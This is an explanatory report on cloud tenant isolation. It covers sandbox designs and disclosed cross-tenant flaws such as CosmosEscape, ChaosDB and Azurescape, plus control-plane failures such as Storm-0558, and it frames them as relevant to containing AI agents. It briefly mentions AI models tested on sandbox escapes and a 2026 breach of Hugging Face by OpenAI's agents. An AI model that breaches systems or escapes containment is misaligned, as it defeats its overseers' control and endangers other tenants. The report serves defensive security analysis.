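# How reliably cloud tenant isolation holds, and what that means for containing AI agents

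## What tenant isolation is and how it can fail

Tenant isolation means that one customer of a cloud service cannot read, change or disrupt what belongs to another. A tenant is a customer whose data or programs share a provider's machines or services with those of other customers. Nearly every customer of the big public clouds, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, is a tenant. Almost anybody can open an account, so a provider has to assume that some tenants are hostile to the rest. Providers rely mostly on software to keep tenants apart.

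Cloud providers share hardware among tenants to save money. In "serverless" computing, customers hand over small programs, called functions, which the provider runs on demand. In a 2020 talk, *Lightweight Virtualization for Serverless Applications*, the AWS engineers Alexandru Agache, Marc Brooker and colleagues compared a server with 384 GB of memory to the smallest function a customer could rent, which had 128 MB. By memory alone, about three thousand such functions would fit on the server. Their paper *Firecracker* (2020) treats this sharing as an economic necessity, and the engineering problem as doing it with little overhead and strong separation. The risk is that a tenant may land on the same server as "an arbitrary and potentially malicious VM", as *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-Tenant Public Clouds* (Varadarajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) puts it.

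### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a customer asks the provider to start a program that will read from a managed database, one the provider runs for customers.

The request carries a token that shows who sent it, and an identity service first verifies the token's cryptographic signature. This keeps tenants separate because none of them can forge another's token, but they still share the identity service and often its signing keys. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, says that anyone who holds a valid signing key can grant themselves access to anything in that key's domain.

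The control plane is the set of provider systems that create, configure, authorise and delete resources. When a customer launches a virtual machine, according to AWS's *Control planes and data planes*, the control plane finds a physical host with room, allocates network interfaces, prepares a storage volume, generates credentials and adds firewall rules. Each step has to attach the right resource to the right account. The same programs act for all tenants, so only permission checks and account identifiers separate them. AWS describes control planes as complicated and keeps the data plane, the systems that carry out customers' work, simpler so that it fails less often. AWS is writing about outages there, but complexity also makes security flaws more likely.

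The managed database is a shared service in the data plane. The provider may give each tenant a separate virtual machine, a separate process, or only separate rows in a common store. In the last case, only the service's query code keeps one tenant from accessing another's data.

A customer's program runs in a container or a virtual machine. In a container, the operating system limits which files, processes and network interfaces the program can see and how much memory and processor time it can use. All the containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel.

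The hypervisor is the software beneath the VMs that creates them and keeps them apart with help from the processor. The VMs on a server share the hypervisor, so a flaw in it, or in the code that imitates disks and network cards for them, can break the separation. AWS has moved part of this work off the main computer. *The Security Design of the AWS Nitro System* (AWS, 2024) describes separate hardware cards for input and output, a security chip that protects the firmware, and a hypervisor that its designers kept as small as they could.

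The last layer is the processor. Its privilege levels and memory tables stop one tenant's program from accessing another's memory. But tenants may still share caches and other internal parts, which can leak information through side channels (unintended signals such as timing).

### What each kind of sandbox shares

A sandbox is any restricted environment for running untrusted code. The main kinds differ in how many layers the neighbours have in common.

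| Arrangement | What neighbouring tenants share | Code that must be correct to keep them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Language-level sandbox | A process, the kernel, the processor | The engine that runs the language, plus any outer sandbox |
| Container | The kernel, the processor | Every part of the kernel that a container can call |
| Ordinary VM | The hypervisor, the processor | The hypervisor and a large body of device-simulation code |
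| MicroVM | The hypervisor, the processor | The hypervisor and a small body of device-simulation code |
| Dedicated host | No processor or memory; still the network, storage services and control plane | The control plane and network, and firmware that the previous customer cannot have altered |

Cloudflare, which runs customers' code in data centres around the world, uses a language-level sandbox. Cloudflare's *Security model* describes thousands of tenants on each machine, many of them inside a single process, with Google's JavaScript engine V8 keeping their memory separate. Giving each tenant its own process could easily take ten times as much processor time. Customers have to supply JavaScript or WebAssembly, a compact format that other languages can compile to, so this design does not suit anyone who needs to run arbitrary programs. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the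 Missing Layer* (2025) credits WebAssembly with a reduced attack surface, while Cloudflare concedes that V8 is extraordinarily complicated and exposes more to attack than a virtual machine does. Both are probably right, because the format limits what a program can do but the engine that compiles it is enormous. Cloudflare compensates with a second sandbox around the whole process, keeps free accounts out of the processes that serve large companies, and says it installs V8's security fixes in under 24 hours.

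Containers on the same server share a kernel, so one kernel flaw can compromise every tenant on that server, as *Aquifer* (2026), a paper on serverless systems, notes. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020) cites earlier findings that Azure ran several tenants' functions in containers on one kernel while AWS gave each tenant its own VM, so a kernel bug could have broken isolation between tenants on Azure but not on AWS.

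A more recent test shows the same difference in practice. In *Layered Sandboxing for AI Agents* (July 2026), Red Hat tried one publicly known Linux kernel flaw against both arrangements. The attack worked from an ordinary container, altering data that a second container on the same machine then read, but it failed from inside a lightweight VM. Red Hat sells the VM-based product, but the result is what one would expect from the architecture. The VM did not stop a program from sending secrets out over the network, because hypervisors aren't designed to do that.

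MicroVMs are virtual machines that simulate few devices so that there is little to attack. AWS's Firecracker is the best known. It has about 50,000 lines of code, while QEMU, a common program for simulating a whole computer, has more than 1.4 million, according to Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020). Firecracker runs AWS's serverless services, and according to *SideKernel* (2026), it also underlies E2B and Vercel Sandbox, two commercial services that host AI agents.

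Code beyond those 50,000 lines also has to be right. Firecracker depends on KVM, a hypervisor that is part of the Linux kernel, and on the host kernel to confine the Firecracker process. Anjali and colleagues measured how much each design relies on the host kernel. Linux offers more than 350 system calls, which programs use to request services from the kernel, and each could give an attacker a way in. Docker's default settings blocked 44 of them for containers, whereas Firecracker was allowed only 36. gVisor, a Google sandbox that handles most of a program's requests in a substitute kernel outside the real one, was allowed 53, or 68 with direct access to the host's network. But under the same test workloads, Firecracker caused the host to execute 77,392 distinct lines of kernel code, more than the 63,163 for programs with no isolation. The figure was 90,595 for containers and 91,161 for gVisor.

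Those two measurements support different conclusions, and the first seems the better guide to security. The lines executed under ordinary workloads show what well-behaved programs use, but a hostile program looks for whatever it can reach. Inside a microVM, it would normally have to take over the Firecracker process before it could use those 36 calls.

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) repeated the exercise on five current products. Under its heavier workload, the host-side programs behind three microVM products made between 8 and 25 different system calls, while gVisor's made 41 and an ordinary container's made 62. The lists of permitted calls had grown since 2020, to 55 for Firecracker and 84 for gVisor. One of the microVM products enforced no such list, so a product sold as a microVM may not restrict its host-side program's system calls in this way. The study covered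 a single operator running untrusted code on its own machines and excluded attacks between tenants and on control planes, so its figures measure contact with the host kernel, not the rate of cross-tenant failure.

A dedicated host keeps other customers off a tenant's processor and memory, but it loses most of the savings from sharing hardware. The tenant still shares the identity service and the control plane with other customers.

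### Kinds and causes of failure

When isolation fails, a tenant can lose confidentiality (another tenant reads its data), integrity (another tenant changes its data) or availability (another tenant slows or stops its service). *Notes on Cloud computing principles* (2015) divides availability into two requirements: a neighbour's heavy load should not slow other tenants down, and a neighbour's crash should not bring down their systems. Availability gets the least research. In *From Hypervisor to Container*, Baviskar, R and Nath (2026) reviewed 118 papers on cloud isolation and found that defences against escapes from virtual machines mostly protect confidentiality and integrity, with few aimed at availability. Providers do work on availability, though; Firecracker, for example, can limit how fast each microVM uses its disk and network.

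What a provider must do after a failure depends more on its cause than on its kind. One cause is a defect in the boundary itself, like the kernel flaw in Red Hat's test, and the remedy is a patch. Another is misconfiguration, where the mechanism works but someone has set it to admit the wrong party. A customer who makes a storage folder public exposes only their own files, while a provider's wrong setting on a shared service can expose everyone who uses it. The third cause is a credential that spans tenants, a key or password that the provider's own systems use to act for many customers at once, as in CosmosEscape, a cross-tenant flaw that researchers disclosed. An intruder with such a credential does not have to break any boundary between tenants, because every check accepts it.

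These causes also differ in blast radius, the number of tenants or systems that one failure exposes. An escape from a microVM puts the other tenants on that server at risk, and one server can run thousands of microVMs. A signing key in an attacker's hands may open accounts worldwide. Causes can also combine, as they did in the 2023 intrusion that the Cyber Safety Review Board investigated. Hackers whom the board linked to China held a Microsoft key that should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a defect in how Exchange Online checked tokens let the key open corporate and government mailboxes too. Together, the key and the defect gave access to essentially any Exchange Online account, which better hypervisors would not have prevented.

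### Why nobody can state a failure rate

No public figure exists for how often tenant isolation fails, and it isn't obvious whether to measure the rate per year, per tenant or per server. According to Amazon Science, Firecracker was already handling trillions of requests a month for hundreds of thousands of customers in 2020. One very serious flaw a year would look negligible next to that many requests, yet it might expose every customer.

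Failures are also hard to count. Cloud providers used to keep quiet about flaws they could fix without customers' help, as Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) acknowledges. Security companies complained about this. Tenable, for example, reported two flaws in an Azure analytics service that it thought could expose other customers' data, and was frustrated when Microsoft patched them silently, according to TechTarget's *Tenable slams Microsoft over Azure vulnerabilities*. In June 2024 Microsoft began to publish CVEs, numbered entries in a public catalogue of flaws, for critical cloud flaws even when customers don't need to act. New rules for the catalogue encourage this but don't require it. The practice has continued, and Security Point Break (2026) reported eight such entries in a single batch that May. A longer list after 2024 may therefore reflect more disclosure rather than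 more flaws.

Customers cannot easily inspect the boundary between tenants themselves. AWS's *Principle 3*, a guide for Britain's health service, calls the boundaries between accounts robust and refers readers who want to know how they work to audit reports, which customers can see under a nondisclosure agreement.

Outside researchers fill part of the gap, but they do not sample at random. The security company Wiz built its framework for analysing tenant isolation around complex customer-facing interfaces, where an outside attacker would start. This is a sensible way to find flaws, but it gives a poor estimate of how common they are across a whole cloud. A lack of published flaws is just as hard to interpret. One of the microVM engines that Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined had no published flaws, but it also had no public programme of automated bug-hunting and no academic study. They call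 its clean record "absence-of-signal, not safety" and refuse to rank it.

Many disclosures end with a statement that the provider found no evidence of exploitation. How much weight that statement deserves depends on what the provider logged and how long it kept the logs. The US State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the 2023 intrusion, using a mailbox-access log available only to customers who paid for a premium service. The Board heard that the break-in may have begun before the published date, because the standard practice was to keep logs for only 30 days. Microsoft had no records that could show how or when the intruders obtained the key. If the State Department had bought the cheaper licence, Microsoft might for a while have honestly reported no evidence of exploitation while the intrusion was in progress.

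The public evidence comes from several kinds of sources, each with limits. A disclosed cross-tenant flaw proves that a boundary was open, sometimes for a known period, but doesn't show how many others are. Investigations of control-plane failures are the best source on blast radius, though they exist mainly for failures too large to hide. Side-channel experiments show what an attacker can extract from shared hardware under conditions the experimenters chose, which may be easier for the attacker than those on a busy commercial server. Only a formal proof can rule out a whole class of defects, but it applies to a mathematical model of the system and depends on stated assumptions about the hardware. When testers have AI models try to escape sandboxes, a success is more informative than a failure, because a newer model or a larger budget might succeed where the first attempt failed. Incidents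 with AI agents lack experimental controls, but they involve real systems with the settings their operators actually used.

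## Cross-tenant flaws disclosed by researchers

Much of the public record on tenant isolation comes from researchers who open an ordinary cloud account, attack the service from that account and report what they find to the provider. They look for cross-tenant flaws, which let one tenant reach another tenant's data or systems. One of the widest is CosmosEscape, which Wiz disclosed on 30 July 2026. Wiz says the flaw could have given an attacker access to every database in one of Microsoft's main cloud services.

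### CosmosEscape

The service is Azure Cosmos DB, a managed database that Microsoft also uses heavily itself, including to store data for Teams, Copilot and Entra ID, its identity service. Customers can query Cosmos DB in several languages, including Gremlin, which is for graphs, meaning data about things and the links between them, such as people and their friends. Most database engines match a query to a fixed set of built-in operations, but Gremlin engines often turn the query into a program and run it under restrictions. That makes them language-level sandboxes, like the one Cloudflare uses. Microsoft used a custom engine, which had presumably received far less outside testing than V8, the engine Cloudflare uses.

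Wiz's *CosmosEscape* describes how researchers ran commands on Microsoft's server by sending a query to their own database. The researchers say that an odd error message made them suspect a custom engine, and that sandboxes of this type have a poor history. Microsoft's restrictions did not cover everything the underlying programming platform could do.

That server belonged to the DB Gateway, which runs customers' queries on clusters that many tenants share. Every Cosmos DB account has a primary key that gives full read and write access. The server stored no customer databases, but it held a signing key that authorized the gateway to fetch an account's primary key when answering a query. This signing key, which Wiz called the Cosmos Master Key, worked for every account, region and query language.

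The same key gave access to the Config Store, a directory of all the accounts in a region with their network settings and owners' identifiers. An attacker could therefore have looked up a particular organisation and targeted its databases directly.

Some customers had closed their databases to the public internet, but this would not have protected them, because the gateway enforces that restriction and anyone who controls the gateway can bypass it. Wiz thought an attacker might also have been able to rewrite the network settings in the directory, though it does not report trying. Microsoft's own databases were equally exposed. An intruder who could alter the data behind an identity service might do damage far beyond Cosmos DB, but Wiz describes that access only as potential and doesn't say what those databases contain.

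Wiz reported the flaw on 20 November 2025. Microsoft acknowledged it that day and blocked the Gremlin entry point on 22 November. The architectural fix, which removed the master key, didn't reach all regions until July 2026, about eight months after the report. InfoQ's *Wiz Discloses CosmosEscape, and Practitioners Debate What Customers Could Have Done* gives the interval as six months, which doesn't fit the dates, but it explains the delay well. The gateway needed a way to open every account, so removing the key meant designing a new credential system for a live service that Microsoft itself depends on.

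For those eight months, the known entry point was closed, but the platform-wide key seems to have stayed in use. Another flaw that let a tenant run code on the gateway might have exposed it again. Microsoft looked for similar entry points with extensive penetration testing and found none. Wiz doesn't say in its account whether Microsoft changed the key in the meantime.

Microsoft told Wiz that an extensive review of access logs found no unauthorised activity apart from the researchers' tests, and that nobody had accessed customer data. As InfoQ points out, neither company has said when the vulnerable engine and the signing key went into service, or what period the log review covered. Cosmos DB launched in 2017, so the flaw could have been exploitable for anywhere from a few weeks to more than eight years. If the logs went back only a few months, a clean review would be very weak evidence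 that nobody had exploited the flaw before then.

The review was also difficult because an intruder's reads may have looked normal. The gateway opened databases with the account's own key, just as an ordinary client does. Microsoft may have had other records that would distinguish an intruder's reads from a client's, such as which machine made each connection. Its assurance may be sound, but outsiders cannot check it.

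InfoQ also found no CVE number for CosmosEscape and no advisory from Microsoft's security response centre, which had published advisories on two earlier flaws in the same database. This seems inconsistent with Microsoft's practice, since June 2024, of giving CVEs to critical cloud flaws even when customers do not need to act. Customers did not need to do anything about CosmosEscape, nor could they have. They could not see the fix being applied and have to take Microsoft's word that it worked.

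Wiz had help from an early version of Atlas, its AI vulnerability researcher, but doesn't say what Atlas contributed. Several of the people involved had been breaking into Azure services for years, so the case is weak evidence about what an AI system would find on its own. Still, if such tools make the search easier, they help attackers as well as Wiz, and attackers are then more likely to find a flaw that stays open for years.

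### ChaosDB, in the same database

Two members of the CosmosEscape team, Nir Ohfeld and Sagi Tzadik, had already broken into Cosmos DB in August 2021 through a flaw they found by accident and named ChaosDB.

At the time, Cosmos DB included a notebook, a tool in which customers write and run code next to their data. Microsoft had switched it on by default, according to CERT-EU's *Microsoft* (2021), an advisory from the European Union's computer emergency team. Each customer's notebook ran in a container inside a virtual machine. According to Wiz's *ChaosDB explained*, code in one of the supported programming languages ran with administrator rights, and the rules limiting network access were set inside the container, where an administrator could remove them.

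From the container, the researchers contacted one of Azure's internal management services and obtained 25 certificates with their private keys, without having to break the virtual machine's isolation. One certificate could be used to decrypt other tenants' primary keys. Another was valid for cluster-management systems in several regions, and anyone could contact some of those systems over the internet. The regional cluster where the researchers started listed more than 500 Cosmos DB instances.

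Wiz reported ChaosDB, a flaw in Microsoft's Cosmos DB, on 12 August 2021, and two days later saw that Microsoft had disabled the notebook feature. Microsoft had revoked some of the credentials by 16 August, and on 23 August it confirmed that the flaw affected several thousand customers. Wiz thought the true number was much larger and probably included most Cosmos DB customers. The two companies seem to disagree about what period to count, since Wiz based its estimate on the flaw having existed for months.

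Microsoft and Wiz also gave different but compatible answers about whether anyone had exploited the flaw. Microsoft told customers it had no indication that anyone but the researcher had obtained their account keys, according to Security Affairs' *ChaosDB, a Critical Cosmos DB flaw affected thousands of Microsoft Azure Customers*. Wiz answered, "We don't know." Wiz advised everyone who had used the notebook feature to generate a new primary key, because a stolen key would still work after Microsoft fixed the flaw. Microsoft therefore couldn't complete the repair alone, and there is no public figure for how many customers replaced their keys.

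Microsoft also said in 2021 that accounts behind a firewall or virtual network had extra protection. In CosmosEscape, a similar setting would not have protected accounts, because the attacker would have controlled the component that enforced it.

### Azurescape and ExtraReplica

Azurescape, a flaw in Azure Container Instances, shows how a sensible design can fail. The service runs customers' containers for them. Microsoft anticipated that an attacker might break out of a container, so it gave each customer's container its own virtual machine, which was meant to stop the attacker from reaching anything that belonged to other customers.

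Unit 42's *Finding Azurescape* (2021) describes how researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks escaped from a container. The software that ran the containers dated from October 2016 and had at least two publicly known escape flaws, one of which Unit 42 had analysed in 2019. The researchers looked around the virtual machine and found no other customer there, so the design had worked up to this point.

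Kubernetes, which managed the containers across a cluster of machines, was also years out of date. Unit 42 tried to exploit a known Kubernetes flaw but failed, because Microsoft had added the fix to its own component for handling customers' commands. But this component also sent the virtual machine a token, a credential with rights over the entire cluster. The virtual machine didn't need it, and Unit 42 guessed that it was left over from an older design. The token gave the researchers control of a cluster with about 120 machines and around 100 customer workloads. Microsoft stopped sending it. Unit 42 then found another way to use the same component against other tenants, and Microsoft patched that too.

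One such attack would have exposed one of the few dozen clusters in a region. When Unit 42 reported the flaw, about 37% of newly created containers ran on Kubernetes clusters, and Microsoft was already moving the service to a different system. But the researchers' own test containers landed on several clusters, so an attacker could presumably have repeated the attack on other clusters.

Unit 42 knew of no abuse. According to TechTarget, Microsoft notified customers whose containers had run on the same clusters as the researchers' and told the rest that they need not act. The notices went to customers the researchers could have harmed, but an earlier intruder could have harmed different ones. Unit 42 advised anyone using the service to revoke privileged credentials placed there before 31 August 2021 and check their access logs.

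In November 2021 another group found that the same service still used outdated container software under some conditions, and they too broke out of their container. *Azure Container Instances Escape* (2022) reports that they could not reach other customers' resources, because each account had its own virtual machine. They also looked for a way to take over the cluster and did not find one. Microsoft patched the escape on 18 January 2022, 40 days after the report. The two cases are close to a controlled comparison, because the container failed in much the same way in both, but in the second no cluster-wide credential was within reach and the virtual machine kept the tenants apart.

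Wiz found ExtraReplica while investigating whether ChaosDB was part of a pattern. It looked for managed services that gave each customer a virtual machine inside the provider's internal network, and chose Azure Database for PostgreSQL Flexible Server. Microsoft had modified PostgreSQL, an open-source database older than cloud computing, to give customers some administrative powers but not all of them. Wiz found a bug in these modifications that let a customer run commands on the server behind their own database.

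From there the researchers could contact other customers' databases over the internal network, even those whose firewall settings refused every connection. They still needed to log in, and a loose check on the names in certificates let them pose as the system account that copies databases for backup. They could then copy another customer's entire database, but not change it. They demonstrated the attack between two accounts they owned.

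Customers who had chosen private network access when they set up the database were safe. The default was public access, and Microsoft did not disclose how many databases used it. Wiz reported ExtraReplica on 11 January 2022. Microsoft fixed the certificate check within two days and had rolled out a fix to every vulnerable database by 25 February. The company said it knew of no attempts to exploit the flaw.

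### The common pattern

| Flaw | Boundaries broken | Blast radius | Time to first fix | Time to full fix | Evidence of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosmosEscape (2025–26) | Query-language sandbox, then a platform-wide signing key | Every Cosmos DB account, according to Wiz | 2 days | About 8 months | Microsoft found none in access logs; period reviewed not public |
| ChaosDB (2021) | Notebook container, then shared certificates | Several thousand customers, according to Microsoft; more, according to Wiz | 2 days | No date; customers had to replace keys | None that Microsoft knew of; Wiz could not tell |
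| Azurescape (2021) | Container, then a cluster-wide token | One cluster at a time, with around 100 customer workloads | Soon after the report; no date | No date; a further route needed its own patch | None that Unit 42 knew of |
| ExtraReplica (2022) | Limits on database users, then the internal network and a certificate check | Databases with public network access; number not public | 2 days | 45 days | None that Microsoft knew of |

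In all four cases, the tenant's code got past a fairly weak boundary and then reached something that belonged to the whole platform. This was a credential in three cases and, in ExtraReplica, an internal network with a faulty login check. The initial break was often harmless by itself. Providers expect containers to fail, and Azurescape would have been a minor problem without the token.

None of the researchers had to defeat a hypervisor. This is only weak evidence that hypervisors are secure, since people who can bypass a defense don't usually test its strength. The flaws do suggest that a provider can put every customer in a separate virtual machine and still fail to isolate them, if a machine can reach a key it shouldn't have access to.

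A full fix took longer when the shared element was more deeply built into the service. Microsoft could stop sending the Azurescape token because nothing needed it. The Cosmos Master Key was needed perhaps thousands of times a second, and removing it took most of a year.

Some cross-tenant flaws work through the victim's own permissions. The security company Tenable published two of these in Google Cloud in 2026. *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Cloud Monitoring Cross-Tenant BigQuery Leak with Custom Dashboard* (2026) describes shared dashboards that run queries with the viewer's permissions, so an attacker could build one that leaked data from the viewer's datasets. *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Cloud Logging Cross-Tenant BigQuery Leak with Log Analytics* (2026) describes a similar problem with links that submit a query when opened. A third flaw, described in *Microsoft Azure Data Explorer Cross-Tenant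 Data Leak with Custom Dashboard* (2026), abused dashboard sharing on Azure, and Tenable rated it critical. These attacks expose the people who open a malicious dashboard or link, not a whole platform at once. Stronger sandboxes would not help against them, because the service is doing what an authorised user appears to have asked.

### AI hosting services

Companies that host AI models face the same problem more directly, because a model can include code, and a service that accepts models from the public therefore runs strangers' code. In 2024 Wiz reported cross-tenant flaws in Hugging Face and Replicate. In both services, the researchers uploaded a malicious model, ran code and reached infrastructure that customers shared. On Replicate this included a queue of customers' requests, which would have let an attacker read or alter other people's prompts and results.

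In 2025 Wiz reported a flaw in NVIDIA's container toolkit, which gives containers access to graphics processors. The flaw let a malicious container take control of the machine it ran on. Because the toolkit is widely used, the flaw mattered wherever a provider ran several tenants' containers on the same graphics server. A provider that gave each tenant a separate virtual machine still had a second boundary between tenants.

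Hugging Face also figures in a 2026 talk by Wiz researchers, along with the software company SAP and Azure Container Instances. The talk was about container registries, the stores from which a cloud fetches packaged programs before running them. Conference Intel's *Push-Pull-Pwn* (2026) summarises the argument: a misconfigured or vulnerable registry can connect environments that are otherwise isolated. If one tenant can change a package that another tenant's machine will later fetch, the attacker's code arrives by the normal delivery route. This is the familiar pattern again, with a shared store in place of a shared key. (The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a separate event.)

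### PEACH, a checklist for isolation

Wiz drew on cases like these for PEACH, its framework for analysing tenant isolation, which is named after five factors. A reviewer follows untrusted data inwards from each customer-facing interface and assesses how well the provider has hardened the environment behind it. Wiz's *Case Study* applies these factors to ChaosDB.

| Factor | What a reviewer would ask | The gap in ChaosDB |
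|---|---|---|
| Privilege | What may the tenant's environment do? | The tenant's virtual machine had access to a shared administrator certificate |
| Encryption | Does each tenant have separate keys? | One shared key protected all the tenants' account keys |
| Authentication | Do internal services check who is calling? | A management server accepted a certificate that the caller had made up |
| Connectivity | Which internal systems can the tenant's environment contact? | Network limits sat inside the container, and the cluster's management interface was within reach |
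| Hygiene | Are stray secrets lying about? | The tenant could obtain unrelated certificates and keys |

This is useful because it covers more than the type of sandbox. ChaosDB had a gap under every heading, even though a container inside a virtual machine would score well on a simple ranking of isolation methods.

CosmosEscape is a harder case for the checklist because the design required the Cosmos Master Key to be where it was, whereas the certificates in ChaosDB should not have been reachable from a notebook and a careful engineer could have removed them. After CosmosEscape, Wiz therefore made a more demanding recommendation. It advises providers to put at least one strong boundary, with a small and well-examined surface, tightly around the code that a tenant controls, and to treat everything inside as hostile. On that view, the mistake was to run tenants' queries in the same place as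 the gateway's credentials. Separating them costs money and reduces speed, which may be why they were together.

PEACH builds on earlier guidance from cloud providers and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and Wiz presents it as one part of a wider threat analysis. PEACH can help a reviewer find weak points, but it doesn't estimate the probability of failure. It also works best for people with inside knowledge of the service. Wiz had to reconstruct the ChaosDB setup "to the best of our understanding", and when it studied Azure's PostgreSQL service, it found no public documentation of how Microsoft separated the tenants. A customer could ask a provider PEACH's questions, but would have to rely on the provider's answers.

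### How many flaws there are, and who finds them

The Open Cloud Vulnerability & Security Issue Database is the obvious place to look for a count of cross-tenant flaws. TechTarget's *Wiz launches open database to track cloud vulnerabilities* reported that two Wiz researchers, Alon Schindel and Amitai Cohen, set it up in June 2022 with Scott Piper, an engineer at the payments company Block. It grew out of Piper's list of providers' mistakes, and anybody can propose an entry. According to Wiz's *The Open Cloud Vulnerability & Security Issue Database*, it was created because providers rarely issued CVEs for their own services and nobody had agreed on how to rate or track flaws in them.

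The database covers security issues of every kind, so its number of entries is not a count of cross-tenant flaws. Neither is the number of cases, 275, in Attacking Cloud Service Providers' *Case Study Library*, which accompanies a textbook on the subject. Wiz gives a narrower list as background to PEACH, with ten examples of cross-tenant flaws or isolation escapes: five in Azure, three in AWS, and one each in Oracle's and IBM's clouds. The total is at least ten, but the list is old and predates CosmosEscape and the Tenable reports.

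Even a complete list of published flaws would omit those that providers fixed without disclosing, and it would count a flaw that exposed one dataset the same as a flaw that exposed every database in a service. *We built a community cloud vulnerability database, now what?* says that providers do not share full details of exposure and impact. Without those details, nobody can work out from a list of flaws how many tenants were at risk or for how long.

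Azure may account for so many of these flaws because its isolation really was worse. Cosmos DB is the best evidence, since researchers took it over in 2021 and again in 2025, both times with credentials that should have been out of a tenant's reach. But researchers also return to where they have succeeded before, as Wiz did when it picked the target for ExtraReplica, and Microsoft makes their work easier. Palo Alto Networks' *What You Need to Know About Azurescape* praises Microsoft for allowing outsiders to test across Azure, and Microsoft paid Wiz $40,000 each for ChaosDB and ExtraReplica. A provider that discouraged such research would have fewer disclosed flaws, even if its cloud were no safer.

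Researchers who looked at other providers have found flaws there too. Omer Amiad of Focal Security found GatewayToHeaven, a flaw in Apigee, Google Cloud's API management service, that let one tenant read and change another's data. Amiad reported it to Google, and it has a CVE from 2025. Wiz's *The cloud has an isolation problem* (2022) describes PostgreSQL services at several providers with the same underlying weakness as Azure's. Each provider had modified the database for its cloud, and the changes let customers run commands on the provider's machines.

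The four main cases come from a small, overlapping group of researchers. Ohfeld and Tzadik worked on ChaosDB, ExtraReplica and CosmosEscape. Yuval Avrahami, who wrote up Azurescape at Palo Alto Networks, is now at Wiz and is the first name on the CosmosEscape report. These researchers know what sort of mistake to look for, so the common pattern is less surprising than it would be from four independent teams. The overlap also means that a few outsiders without source code repeatedly found cross-tenant flaws in the services of one of the largest companies in the world.

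The researchers also have commercial motives. Wiz and Palo Alto Networks sell cloud security, and publicizing the flaws they find helps advertise their products. In March 2025 Google agreed to buy Wiz for $32 billion, so by the time of CosmosEscape, Wiz's findings about Azure concerned a direct rival of its prospective owner. But Microsoft confirmed the reports, paid for some of them and spent eight months rebuilding a core service because of one. The motives could have more effect on what the companies choose to investigate and on their estimates of how many customers were at risk, such as the disputed figure for ChaosDB. Microsoft has better data on how many customers were at risk, but it has an incentive to make the number look small.

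Providers can argue that the system worked, because outside researchers found these flaws, Microsoft usually blocked the entry point within two days, and nobody has shown that any customer lost data. That is a good record of responding to reports, but it is weaker evidence about the period before each report, when the flaw was open and Microsoft didn't know about it.

The one piece of evidence on whether providers would have noticed an intruder in that time comes from Wiz's research on Google's PostgreSQL service in 2022. Wiz broke out of the container and on to the host virtual machine, which set off alerts, and Google's security team emailed it while it was still exploring. Wiz said it had been doing similar research at most of the major cloud providers for a year, and this was the first time anyone had caught it. Some providers may have seen the activity and recognised it as research,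 or chosen to watch in silence. But if most of them missed it, they could have missed real intruders too, unless they found them in a later review of the logs.

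## Failures of the provider's control plane

The Cosmos Master Key gave access to every account in one database service, but compromising other parts of a cloud's control plane can expose more. The identity service authenticates callers, the key stores hold the secrets used to prove identity, and the systems that manage machines and networks set the rules that separate tenants. An attacker who controls one of these can issue a token in a victim's name, or change a network rule so that their own machine can connect to the victim's. The lower layers accept these requests because they look the same as the owner's. Confidential computing, which encrypts a machine's memory so that even the provider can't read it, only partly limits what such an attacker can do.

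Tenants share the control plane, so an accident in it can also affect all of them at once. An ordinary outage doesn't expose anyone's secrets, but it shows how many customers depend on the same few programs and what those customers can still do when the programs stop.

### Storm-0558 and the stolen signing key

In 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen consumer signing key to break into Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The Cyber Safety Review Board counted 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts among the victims, who included the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China. The intruders copied about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone and had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

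That is few victims for a key that could open almost every mailbox. Microsoft believes the group held back, weighing what it wanted to read against the risk of discovery. The key could also have given access to other applications that trusted it, though Microsoft is confident from its logs that the group attacked only Exchange Online. If Microsoft is right, the attackers' caution limited the damage more than any boundary between tenants did.

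The State Department noticed because its security staff had written their own alert, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, which flagged unusual access to mailboxes. The alert had raised false alarms before, and this activity could have passed for normal. Staff told Microsoft on 16 June 2023. Microsoft first suspected compromised devices or stolen credentials, and didn't discover until 26 June that somebody was forging tokens with one of its own keys. The mistake is understandable, because systems that check tokens accept a forged one as genuine if its signature is valid.

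Few of the other victims could have found the intrusion themselves. The Commerce Department learned of it from Microsoft on 23 June. Microsoft first said that the intruders had taken data on 21 June, but logs later showed access from 6 June. Microsoft had not collected detailed mailbox logs from that period for Commerce to search, because the department had not bought the premium licence.

Microsoft had issued the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. Its consumer identity system, which was more than twenty years old, relied on staff to replace keys by hand. In 2021 Microsoft linked a major outage to this manual process and stopped replacing the keys altogether, which avoided more such outages but made the theft of a key much more serious. It had no alarm for old keys, so this one still worked two years later.

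When the Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key. It had 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer that could break the cryptography. In September 2023 it had told the public that the key most probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a failed program's memory, that had ended up on a less protected network. In 2021 the same group had taken over the account of an engineer who had access to that network. But Microsoft had never found a crash dump containing the key. It realised soon after publication that its statement was wrong and told the Board in November, but did not correct the public version until March 2024.

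The Board argues that an unexplained theft is far more serious than an explained one, because the company cannot know whether the same method would still work. The Board also could not determine whether the group had taken other keys.

### Entra ID actor tokens

An attacker might not need to steal a key. In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service for organisations, that could have given him control of almost any organisation using the service (*One Token to rule them all*, 2025).

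Microsoft's services use undocumented credentials called actor tokens when one service acts for a user in another. An old API for the Entra ID directory accepted these tokens without properly checking which tenant they came from. An attacker with their own tenant could therefore have posed as an administrator in someone else's. An administrator can create accounts, gain access to the organisation's email and files, and take over whatever it runs in Azure. Mollema tested the flaw only in tenants he was allowed to use.

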